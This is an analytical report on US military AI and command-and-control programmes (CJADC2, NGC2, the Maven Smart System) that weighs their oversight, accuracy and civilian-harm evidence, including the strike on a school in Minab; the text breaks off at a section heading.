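GAO audited CJADC2 from December 2022 to April 2025 and interviewed officials from all 11 combatant commands. It found that DoD had no framework to guide investment in CJADC2 or measure its progress. The Air Force was developing its Advanced Battle Management System, the Army was running experiments called Project Convergence, and the Navy had Project Overmatch. At least eight combatant commands also had large data-sharing projects of their own. Officials at several commands could not explain how their work fitted into CJADC2, and some wanted guidance on what to do first. GAO concluded that if this continued, CJADC2 would probably arrive much more slowly and inefficiently, "if at all".

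Some of these separate efforts have produced results. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office runs experiments about every three months to test ways of combining live data. U.S. Central Command told GAO that methods from one experiment had let it identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours. In another, the office connected an operations system to a logistics system. Planners used to merge information from the two in documents and slides, but can now see immediately whether supplies will support a plan.

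The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps runs its own series of experiments. Its targeting team processed 55 targets a day during one operation, and officials believed that more advanced AI could raise this to 5,000, or one every 17 seconds around the clock. Neither this figure nor Central Command's measures how many of the targets were correct. Faster processing is valuable when the data is right, but it leaves less time to discover a relayed copy or a misidentified vehicle. Spending five minutes checking each of 5,000 targets would take 52 people a full eight-hour shift.

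Several of the obstacles GAO identified are not technical. Agencies often mark data with tighter restrictions than necessary, and the markings are difficult to change later. Intelligence agencies keep databases that most of the military can't reach. Two allies that each share data with the United States but not with each other cannot use the same network. Leaders of the CJADC2 team told GAO that they lacked the authority to solve such problems, and officials knew of no one else working on several of them.

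Some officials also worried about depending on one supplier, because the experiments relied on one contractor's AI software. That concern matters more now that the Pentagon has chosen a single product, the Maven Smart System, as the core of CJADC2.

GAO recommended that DoD create a framework to guide investment and track progress, share lessons from experiments across the department, and identify and address the main obstacles. DoD agreed with the last two recommendations and partly agreed with the first, saying its existing process for managing groups of related programmes would provide the necessary information as it matured. GAO accepted that this could largely work, but the process was not yet fully in place for CJADC2. GAO lists all three recommendations as open until it can confirm what DoD has done in response.

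### Sharing with allies

The "combined" part of CJADC2 is the furthest from its stated goal, which is for each approved partner to view and act on data from every other partner's command systems. In July 2025 the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD’s Implementation* found that the United States still shared classified information with allies through many separate networks. The Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, acknowledged some progress towards data-centric security but judged that the separate networks did not support the goal.

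DoD's planned replacement is the Secret and Below Releasable Environment (SABRE), which the Air Force is developing. It would give commands and their partners shared chat, email, files, voice and video. The Inspector General's team watched SABRE in a 2024 demonstration with allies, but could not determine how far it would meet CJADC2's needs because the Air Force had not defined what a complete SABRE should do. Programme staff said such software keeps changing, so it may never have a clear finishing point. That is reasonable, but testers still need a defined standard to measure each release against.

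The department also had no standard for tags on data that it shares with partners. Data-centric security depends on these tags, so the lack of a standard undermines the whole method. If one command marks a report as releasable to "AUS" and another's software recognises only "Australia", a strict system will withhold the report from an ally who should have it, while a lax one may release a report to someone who should not have it. DoD had no standard process for assessing the risks of such networks either, so commanders were building them to their own criteria. An official on the Joint Staff said the existing process, which dates from when security relied on protected network boundaries, could not assess a data-centric network effectively.

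DoD agreed with all of the Inspector General's recommendations. A departmental committee had approved a common assessment process in March 2025, on condition that it review the process after six months, and the Inspector General closed that recommendation. The Air Force expected to define SABRE's minimum standards by August 2025, and the Chief Information Officer's staff were developing tagging standards in line with allied specifications. The recommendations on minimum standards and tagging remained open when the Inspector General published the findings.

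### The Army's four layers

The Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is a narrower project than CJADC2, with contracts, users and test reports. The Army intends it to replace separate systems for artillery, logistics, airspace and other tasks with applications that all use the same data. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) describes four layers, which roughly follow the path of data from sensor to screen.

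| Layer | What it does | Funding request, fiscal year 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | Moves data by radio and satellite | $1,742 million |
| Infrastructure | Provides computers and storage, with or without a cloud connection | $1,211 million |
| Data | Gives all applications a common source of data, with analytical and AI services | $140 million |
| Application | Provides the maps and tools that soldiers use | $215 million |

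Nearly 90 per cent of the total of about $3.3 billion is for the two lower layers. The data layer, which has to reconcile formats and supply the common picture, gets about 4 per cent. Radios for thousands of vehicles cost more than software, so this small share doesn't show that the Army is neglecting the data layer. But new radios alone won't prevent double counting or mismatched tracks.

The Army tried out the idea at Fort Irwin in California in March 2025. That July, it chose a team led by Anduril as the first to develop a prototype, according to the U.S. Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award* (2025). Anduril's version went to the 4th Infantry Division in Colorado. The Army soon chose Lockheed Martin to lead a second version for the 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii, which tested it on its existing communications equipment.

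In June 2026, after ten months of exercises, the Army chose a single data layer for both systems. The U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) names Anduril as the lead for this layer, which is built around its Lattice software and Palantir's Foundry, with Raft supplying tools to translate data. Lockheed Martin continues to lead the work at the 25th Infantry Division. A common layer removes the need to translate between two Army systems that do the same job, but one fault or intruder could affect every unit that uses it. Lattice also ran on the drone boats that went idle together off California in May 2025.

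### "We cannot control who sees what"

Gabriele Chiulli, a chief technology officer in the Army's information office, had warned of such an intruder in a memo signed on 5 September 2025, early in the prototype's development. Stone, reporting for Reuters, quotes the memo: "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing". Chiulli added that the Army could not verify that the software itself was secure. For these reasons, and because the platform hosted other companies' applications, Chiulli wrote that the Army must treat it as "very high risk". An enemy might get into the system and stay there undetected, according to The Sunday Guardian.

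These weaknesses make one another worse. A command network reaches down to handheld devices near the front, where an enemy may capture one. If the system doesn't limit what each user can see, one captured device could expose far more than its owner's mission. If it keeps no record of what users do, investigators can't find out what the enemy took. A flaw in an unchecked third-party application could also let someone alter data as well as read it, and a moved or deleted track would then reach every commander through the shared picture they trust.

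The Army responded that it had already reduced the risks, according to Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. Anduril called the memo an "outdated snapshot", and Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. Both replies could be true. The memo described an early prototype, and prototypes are built partly to find such faults. Palantir's platform could also be secure even if the applications running on it were not.

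In a live-fire exercise in Colorado that September, soldiers used the same prototype to fire 26 howitzer missions, according to Anduril. Such an exercise can show that fire orders reach the guns, but not whether anyone else could have read or changed them. Chiulli's office caught the problem because it had to authorise the system and was not responsible for delivering it.

By August 2026 the Army had made security checks routine. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that security teams scan new software continuously, as they add it and while it is in use. Every application also goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers use it. Army Cyber Command has assessed the defences during exercises and passed its findings to the developers. These measures directly address the warning about unvetted software. They show less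 about whether the limits on what each user can see work, because those limits depend on correct tags and permissions as well as clean code.

### From Colorado to the Mojave Desert

The 4th Infantry Division tested NGC2 almost every month from August 2025 to March 2026 in the Ivy Sting series. After the exercise in January and February, the Army's test command reported progress in all four layers, including the AI tools and data exchange with allies. GAO reports that the command judged the transport layer resilient and effective but noted that the exercise had not fully stressed it. Five months after Chiulli's memo, the testers still planned to examine some of the hardest questions: how the data layer and the cloud work together over poor or broken connections, how to simplify data translation, and where the system was vulnerable.

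A larger exercise in May added cyber and electronic attacks modelled on real threats. That month, the 25th Infantry Division linked sensors, artillery and airspace control between Hawaii, the mainland United States and the Philippines.

The largest test, Project Convergence Capstone 6, took place in July 2026 at Fort Irwin, in the Mojave Desert. *Army's new battlefield command system ready to scale* (Terrill, 2026) describes a ten-day event with some 10,000 participants, 90 technologies and a dedicated opposing force. Patrick Ellis, the general commanding the 4th Infantry Division, called NGC2 "functional but not optimized". The computers ran poorly in the heat, and soldiers cooled them with T-shirts soaked in ice water. New drones that soldiers used there had no connection to NGC2 at the time, according to *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (Lawrence, 2026).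 Someone therefore had to add the drones' data to the shared picture by other means, which is the problem NGC2 is supposed to solve.

Army leaders declared the test a success and the system "ready to scale", but DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) reports that some parts of the prototype might not go forward. In the U.S. Army's *Army leaders*, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll argued that the greatest risk was "not moving fast enough", because the side that senses, processes and strikes fastest will win. Speed is an advantage when both sides can find each other within minutes. But the public accounts of these exercises include no error rates for tracks, no count of duplicate or missing objects, and no measure of how often commanders acted on wrong data, so it is hard to know whether faster decisions were also better.

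In September the III Armored Corps in Texas began to receive the transport and infrastructure layers, which replace a network the Army had been fielding since 2004 (Lawrence, 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*). The next month Anduril announced a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years, starting with $162.8 million to bring the common data layer to I Corps. That corps commands four divisions in the Pacific, where units may be thousands of miles apart and communications often break. These conditions will test the connections much harder than the exercises in Colorado did. Nine companies also received contracts totalling $93.6 million to build applications (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*).

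### An unfinished schedule and an unknown price

The Army tentatively aims to give all four layers to 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032. In August 2026, GAO found that the Army had no schedule for which units would receive them each year after 2027, and no estimate of the whole effort's lifetime cost. GAO praised the Army for gathering soldiers' opinions and remaining flexible about technology, but concluded that the Army could not know whether it had enough time and money to reach its goal.

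Rough arithmetic supports the concern. If the 4th Infantry Division counts as complete, 14 divisions and corps remain. In February 2026 officials put annual costs, including equipping two units a year, at several billion dollars. At that rate the Army would equip 12 more by the end of 2032, two short of its goal. ExecutiveGov reports a faster plan of two to three divisions a year, and three units a year would be enough to meet the goal. Equipping the 4th Infantry Division cost more than $1 billion by the Army's estimate. Eleven divisions at that price would cost over $11 billion, excluding the corps headquarters and upkeep. Later divisions may be cheaper than the first, though officials expect armoured divisions to cost more than airborne ones.

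DoD agreed with both of GAO's recommendations, which were to produce and keep up to date a detailed schedule and a preliminary estimate of lifetime costs. It said Army cost specialists were already checking an estimate. Congress had shown similar concern in the defence bill for fiscal year 2026. According to Defense Daily, the final version would hold back half of the Army's NGC2 money until the Army gave more information on buying, testing and fielding. In October 2026 the head of the formation responsible for fielding NGC2 said the timing would depend on available resources (Ceder, 2026, *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*).

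The design makes NGC2's final price hard to state. Michael Kaloostian, one of the generals in charge of planning the system, told companies in January 2026 that it "will never be finished", because it must keep changing with technology (the U.S. Army's *Army leaders encourage industry to 'bring your core strength'*). Each new application, radio or sensor can introduce another format to translate, another set of permissions and another way for a copied report to be mistaken for independent confirmation, so the Army will have to repeat its checks on the whole chain for as long as it keeps adding to it. A lifetime cost estimate that leaves out those checks will be too low.

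## The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon has chosen the Maven Smart System, made by the data analytics company Palantir, as the core of CJADC2. It puts data from many sensors on one map, marks possible targets, and sends strike requests from the analyst who spots one to the officer who approves the attack. Every US combatant command uses it. The system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to label objects in drone video.

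### From drone video to a targeting system

In 2017 American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. The journalist Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about Maven, says in the interview *Project maven military ai katrina manson* that analysts sometimes watched as little as 4 per cent of it. Bob Work, then deputy defence secretary, set up a team under Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, to automate much of this work.

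Cukor and his backers always meant to use AI for targeting as well as surveillance, according to *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* (Manson, 2026). Cukor also pushed the forces to use minimally tested models in real wars, arguing that this was the only way to improve the models and teach troops to work with them. The first models reached Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026). Google, an early partner, left the project in 2018 after protests over its part in AI targeting, and Palantir replaced it.

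In 2020 the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps began building a targeting process around Maven. The Department of War traces the corps' Scarlet Dragon exercises to a tabletop session at corps headquarters. That summer, at the corps' base in North Carolina, a program scanned satellite images and suggested a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers agreed, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024).

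The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images, took over the Maven programme in January 2023, ExecutiveGov reports. The agency's part, NGA Maven, supplies vision models, while the Maven Smart System is Palantir's platform for using their output. Speaking as the agency's director, Whitworth (2025) said in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* that NGA Maven had 20,000 active users. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the number of people using Maven at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. In August 2024, Whitworth said that Maven had slowed because it still had the computing power of 2017.

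### From an image to an approved strike

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, publicly demonstrated the workflow in March 2026 (DefenseScoop, *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition*). *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains the version that the XVIII Airborne Corps used.

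The platform takes in more than 150 data feeds, by Manson's count, and lays them over a single map. A satellite photo of a missile launcher, for example, appears alongside drone video, radar data, weather reports and the positions of friendly troops. Each user sees only what their role and clearance allow.

A vision model searches the picture and marks the launcher, typically with a box, a label and a score. An analyst then looks at the marked spot and decides whether the model is right. In Stanley's demonstration, three clicks turned an object on the map into a detection, which moved into the targeting workflow as a possible strike target.

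The software next proposes ways to attack, such as with a rocket battery 40 kilometres away or an aircraft already in the air, and a user picks one. The request goes up the chain of command for approval and then to the unit that will fire. Afterwards, analysts can store their damage assessment in the same software. Stanley said decision-makers used to consult eight or nine separate systems for this work.

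The analyst who reviews a detection is best placed to catch an error, because the approving officer mostly sees confirmed targets. When a strike goes wrong, the approval record helps investigators much more if it also preserves the image, the model version and the detection score.

Some targets are fixed sites that planners take from intelligence files rather than from detections. Outdated intelligence of this kind reportedly caused the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026.

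Maven added language models later than vision models. In March 2026 Air Force Times reported that Maven used Claude, a model made by Anthropic, to rank targets by strategic importance and to draft legal justifications for strikes. Errors in such text are harder to spot than a box drawn in the wrong place on an image. If the target file wrongly describes a building as a barracks, the model can write a fluent and legally sound justification for attacking a barracks, and a lawyer who reads only the draft has no reason to object.

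After a dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon planned to move all classified AI work off the company's models by October 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Whatever the military had learned about Claude's mistakes in ranking targets would be little help in predicting a replacement model's mistakes.

### How accurate the detections were

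Maven's developers first trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), citing figures from Manson's book, reports that the first generation detected objects with an accuracy below 30 per cent in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 per cent. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the book, describes a case of distribution shift in which models that succeeded 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan succeeded 30 per cent of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine the models performed poorly with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

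The best-known figures are from 2024, when Bloomberg published Pentagon data that Air Force Times later repeated.

| Period | Conditions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| First generation, from 2017 | New terrain, uncertain conditions | Below 30%, at times below 10% |
| Date not given | Afghanistan | 70% |
| Date not given | Philippines | 30% |
| Published 2024 | Overall | About 60% (human analysts 84%) |
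| Published 2024 | Bad weather or poor visibility | Below 30% |

These figures are out of date because NGA has kept working on the models, and its newer public figures measure other things. In May 2025 Whitworth said that the delay in running the models had fallen by 80 per cent in a year, and argued that the best way to judge a year's work was "how quickly you're running inference". That measures how fast a model produces answers, but not whether they are correct.

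NGA has also begun to accredit vision models against set criteria. It had approved two by the time of Whitworth's speech, and by May 2026 it was inviting companies into a 90-day process, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026). This is an improvement on using minimally tested models in war, though Whitworth announced no scores for the two approved models.

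Maven could find more targets than human analysts despite its lower score in the 2024 comparison, because it can scan much more video. If 100 launchers appeared at evenly spread times in a week's video, analysts who watched 4 per cent of it and recognised 84 per cent of what they saw would find about three. A model that scanned all of it and recognised 60 per cent would find 60. This assumes that the published 60 per cent figure is recall rather than precision, which is unclear.

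Precision matters just as much at this scale. Whitworth said that the agency gets millions of detections a day. If a model with 99 per cent precision made one million detections, 10,000 would be false, and analysts would have to find them.

An analyst and a model checking the same image can also miss fewer objects together than either would alone. If the model misses 40 per cent of objects, the analyst misses 16 per cent, and their misses are unrelated, only about 6 per cent of objects will escape both. In practice, objects that one misses tend to be hard for the other to spot too. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times, in an article that Air Force Times carried, that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged. He expects it to work better in large offensives against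 targets in the open.

Analysts also cannot rely on high confidence scores alone. In 2021, an experimental Air Force targeting model, separate from Maven, was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions, although its confidence score was 90 per cent.

Probasco reports that soldiers in the XVIII Airborne Corps switched algorithms off when they noticed accuracy falling. On one occasion changing weather had degraded an algorithm, and the developers improved it after soldiers told them. Human oversight is supposed to work this way, but errors are easier to notice in an exercise, where somebody knows where the practice targets are, than in a war, where nothing on the screen shows that the algorithm has missed a launcher.

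### Twenty people instead of two thousand

Probasco's study is also the source of the most quoted claim about Maven's efficiency, which is that the corps, with about 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That earlier cell had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in US military history.

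The study covers how the Army and its contractors built the system, and Probasco explicitly leaves out the system's details and how forces use it. The researchers interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise. They did not measure how many of the cell's targets were correct, how many real ones it missed, or what harm its choices would have done to civilians. The comparison is also between exercises, which end with live fire at practice targets, and a war. Probasco doesn't explain whom each headcount includes, so the figure of 20 may leave out company engineers and the agency staff who supply the feeds. Even if the true number were ten times higher, though, the reduction in staff would be very large.

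Army leaders hope to go further and have units make 1,000 good decisions an hour, each either choosing or dismissing a target. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

An NGA official told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the United States could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and that language models had raised it to 5,000. In practice, US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, but Stanley's total of 13,000 in 38 days averages about 340 a day. Stanley said Maven helped but did not say how many of the targets it had found or how many were correctly identified.

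Officials and users still make a strong case for Maven. Stanley pointed out that people who stare at video for 16 hours get tired and miss things. Army artillery staff used to have no easy access to satellite images, and requesting, matching and approving a strike by hand left plenty of room for error. According to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, commanders who once waited hours for new satellite images now get them in minutes with targets already marked. Probasco told DefenseScoop that Maven is growing "because people like it". Cukor wanted fewer mistaken killings of civilians, allies and American troops.

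Faster work could serve that last aim. If Maven cuts the time to prepare a strike from two hours to ten minutes, staff can spend another half hour checking the target and still finish 80 minutes sooner. But a commander can also use the saved time to strike more targets, and a goal of 1,000 decisions an hour suggests that use.

### Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026 The Intercept and Airwars, a group that records civilian harm from air strikes, published an analysis of whether civilians had become safer after Maven arrived. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that AI had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The analysis compares Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after December 2017. The table below gives the results as Bot Mutiny reports them, with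 deaths per strike calculated from the other rows.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reports of civilians killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier average number of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths reflect a higher average per strike, which a few very deadly strikes could explain. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from one in seven (about nine of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), but these numbers are small enough to leave the share uncertain. If the underlying risk had not changed, chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly a quarter of the time.

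Any of several other changes at about the same time could have raised both the number of strikes and the harm from each. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, a strike had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules, let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and used more private contractors. Shabibi's analysis acknowledges these factors.

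Later strike numbers also suggest that policy matters more than software. Common Dreams cites counts of 48 US strikes in Somalia during President Obama's eight years, 63 in 2019 alone under President Trump, and 51 during President Biden's four years. US forces presumably still had Maven under Biden, yet they struck far less often.

Maven may still have contributed. It was meant to find more targets faster, so if it worked, one would expect more strikes. To separate its effect from that of the new rules, researchers would need to compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, in the same period and under the same rules. Information about which strikes used it is classified. The casualty counts are also disputed. The Intercept (2020) reported that in early 2020 US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of operations in Somalia.

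For the same reasons, the public also has no good evidence that Maven protects civilians. Palantir told The Intercept and Airwars that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but Bot Mutiny's summary of the reply contains no figures.

During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two of the three men inside died. The survivor, who lost an arm, said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is right, Maven still detected the vehicle correctly, and the case would count as a success in a test of detection accuracy. The mistake would have been about who was inside, which the model could not identify.

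In February 2024, US Central Command's chief technology officer said that Maven's algorithms had helped identify targets for strikes in Iraq, the first such public statement about particular strikes. Airwars reports that the Pentagon later admitted the strikes caused one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as a 20-year-old student.

### The order to make Maven permanent

On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered officials to make the Maven Smart System a program of record by the end of September. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that the main practical effect would be what Feinberg's memo called "stable funding". He also promised rigorous testing standards and clear lines of accountability. Commanders had by then used the system in real conflicts for years, so any such testing would come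 after they had begun to depend on it.

Under the order, Stanley's office takes over running the platform from NGA, and the Pentagon's research and engineering office gains the authority to approve its security. The research office also helps steer the transition, so it has a reason to keep to the timetable, unlike the office that warned about NGC2's security. One former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that such a rushed effort probably contained security flaws. Probasco, who thinks the programme is important, also called the timeline aggressive.

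Public accounts do not show whether the Pentagon met the September deadline. Eight days before the deadline, Harper wrote of the transition only that the memo had ordered it, and the officials quoted spoke about user numbers and a shortage of secure computing power. Feinberg had allowed the research office to adjust the dates if a task would interrupt service to commanders.

In November the Pentagon renamed Stanley's office the Super Intelligence Office, according to Newsroom America. Experts then urged it to share the kind of information it used to publish (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

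Maven has spread well beyond targeting. The Marine Corps extended licences to authorised personnel at every level of the commands it covers from 1 October 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). The Coast Guard included the system in its modernisation plan the next month (Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon is also adding data to it on logistics, force readiness, supply chains and budgets.

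The war with Iran gave the department a reason to extend Maven to logistics, because planners lacked a good way to plan operations around a 90-day forecast of their munitions. Stanley said that the department is very good at using data tactically but not at connecting it to supply and procurement. Maven's success in targeting is weak evidence that it will fix this, because a forecast of missile stocks depends on correct entries from depots and factories, which better image recognition won't provide.

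### One supplier

In May 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract, worth up to $480 million, for the Maven Smart System. A year later the Pentagon raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. NATO began using a version in spring 2025. That October, Manson learned that ten NATO members were seeking the system for their own forces, so many allies may come to rely on the same company.

Many other companies contribute to Maven. Probasco counted at least 21 software and AI firms, and Manson later put the number at more than 50. In its early years the programme often gave several firms the same task and kept the best result, and at times it had two developers compete on the user interface. The lead contractor could also drop a supplier quickly. Palantir later became the main supplier of the interface and workflow software, where the Pentagon's dependence on a supplier is greatest. The Pentagon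 can replace a vision model without most users noticing, but replacing the platform would mean retraining more than 100,000 people and rebuilding the connections to its feeds.

The Marine Corps calls the system "government-owned, contractor-operated" and says its data and interfaces belong to the Defense Department. Stanley has described it as "Palantir's software-as-a-service product" and would rather pay for a licence than own software, because the company then does the development. Owning the data protects the government only if another company's software can use the data and the permissions and approval records attached to it.

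Stanley has also said that Maven replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. Staff now switch between screens much less, but if the military retires the old systems completely, an outage or a contract dispute would leave it without a fallback. To test how serious that risk is, one command could try to run its targeting for a week on another company's software, using only the data and interfaces that the government owns.

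## The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Within two weeks a preliminary US military inquiry found that American forces were responsible. Their target data still described the building as part of the naval base next door. US forces were using the Maven Smart System to choose targets that day, but people close to the case give different accounts of how much it contributed to the strike.

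### From naval base to school

The school building once belonged to a base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy. In *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, a New York Times article of 11 March 2026, Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues reported that satellite images show a fence going up between the school and the base from 2013 to 2016. The watchtowers disappeared, three public entrances opened, a sports field appeared on the asphalt, and the walls became blue and pink. The base stayed in use, so the school was on the same block as a lawful target.

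In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. The note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the database. A US official told the Associated Press that the people who developed the targets did not know the building was a school (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, 2026).

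The Decoder also cites a report that the imagery used for the target was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the fence and play areas were already there, so its age can't be the whole explanation. Either nobody looked closely at the imagery, or reviewers treated the label as settled and interpreted the imagery to fit.

### The morning of the strike

Teachers at the school heard that bombs had begun falling on Tehran at around 9.40 and started phoning parents to collect their children. Many children were still waiting when the missiles hit. Accounts of the time of the strike range from 10.30 to about 11.30. A teacher who survived remembered the first missile at around 11.16 and the second less than a minute later, according to Airwars (2026).

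A UN fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the school building "was the intended point of impact". YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026), an advocacy site's summary of the mission's report, describes one missile striking the lower floor and another the upper floor, where children had moved. Some other accounts mention three strikes. The missiles apparently hit their intended target, which had been misidentified, as the Tornado was in 2003.

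Counts of the dead differ. Iranian state media reported 168 dead soon after the strike, but in April the prosecutor of Minab County lowered the figure after further investigation. Amnesty International and the UN mission published totals close to the prosecutor's. Airwars identified victims by name from many sources.

| Source | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Airwars, updated October 2026 | At least 157, all named | 123 |
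| Minab prosecutor, April 2026 | 156, including a six-month fetus | 120 pupils |
| Amnesty International | 156 | More than 120 |
| UN mission, September 2026 | 156 or 157, depending on the report | 123 |
| Iranian state media | 168 in most reports; 182 in some | Most; 168 where the total is 182 |
| Iranian officials, March 2026 | At least 175 | Most |

The figures of 156 and 157 are the best supported. Airwars used the prosecutor's list as one of its sources, so the two figures are not fully independent, but Airwars also looked for separate confirmation of the names.

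### A database from the 1980s

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which analyses foreign militaries for the Pentagon, had labelled the school as a military target. It stores such information mainly in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in updates. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official target database. There were similar problems in Syria in the mid-2010s, when some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

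DIA began developing a replacement in 2018, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), which is meant to collect and combine data automatically. GAO's *Defense Intelligence* (2020) reported that the existing system could not meet current needs. It also found that MARS would be hard to build because it has to take in text, images and intercepted signals, and no single data model can handle them all. Future users were unsure whether their comments influenced the design, so GAO recommended a detailed plan for involving them. DIA issued one in June 2021 and GAO closed the recommendation, but the move to MARS is now years behind schedule.

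If MARS had been finished, it might have brought the analyst's note and the target entry together, but a person or a rule would still have had to change the entry.

Using a faster system with an old database increases the number of errors that reach a strike list, even if the software copies every entry perfectly. If 1 in 1,000 military sites passes into civilian use each year and nobody updates the entries, about 1 per cent of them will be wrong after ten years. Staff who prepare 100 targets a day from that database would include one such site on average, and staff who prepare 1,000 would include ten. Maven reportedly suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. If a proper check takes half an hour per target, checking 1,000 targets takes 500 hours, compared with 50 hours for 100.

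Repeated reviews do not help much if they all trust the same label. Three independent reviews, each with an even chance of spotting the mistake, would all miss it one time in eight, but reviewers who trust the same label would tend to miss it together. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis published in March, warns that software can pass on an old label with a "false aura of analytical confidence".

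The same mistake has happened without AI. In 1999 the CIA gave the military wrong data, based partly on outdated maps, and American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. Planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then the agency's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because its workforce was "spread thin".

### Whether anyone vetted the target

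US doctrine separates vetting, in which analysts examine whether the intelligence about a proposed target is accurate, from validation, in which staff examine whether striking it would comply with the commander's guidance and the law. A school wrongly labelled as a naval building can pass every validation. Just Security points out that a military lawyer who relied on DIA's label would not have found the error either.

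Vetting is optional. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it requested vetting for the school. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign. That is evidence of what officers normally expect, but it doesn't show that the school was vetted. If analysts vetted the school, the inquiry needs to explain how they missed the fence, the playground and the school's presence online. If they did not, the command skipped the step designed to catch this error.

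Later checks should have provided further chances to catch the error. Officers who receive old data from DIA are supposed to update it with imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, but sometimes don't when events move fast, according to Barnes and colleagues. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that reviewers also look over planned targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can request a computer comparison of old and new satellite pictures. Nobody has established publicly whether they did. The order of these steps is also a weakness, because the software best suited to finding a new wall is used only after a person becomes suspicious.

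Haste is a poor excuse for the strike, because the building was fixed and the base had probably been on a list that the military compiled over decades. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was Project Maven's founding director, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs.

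### Competing accounts of AI's part

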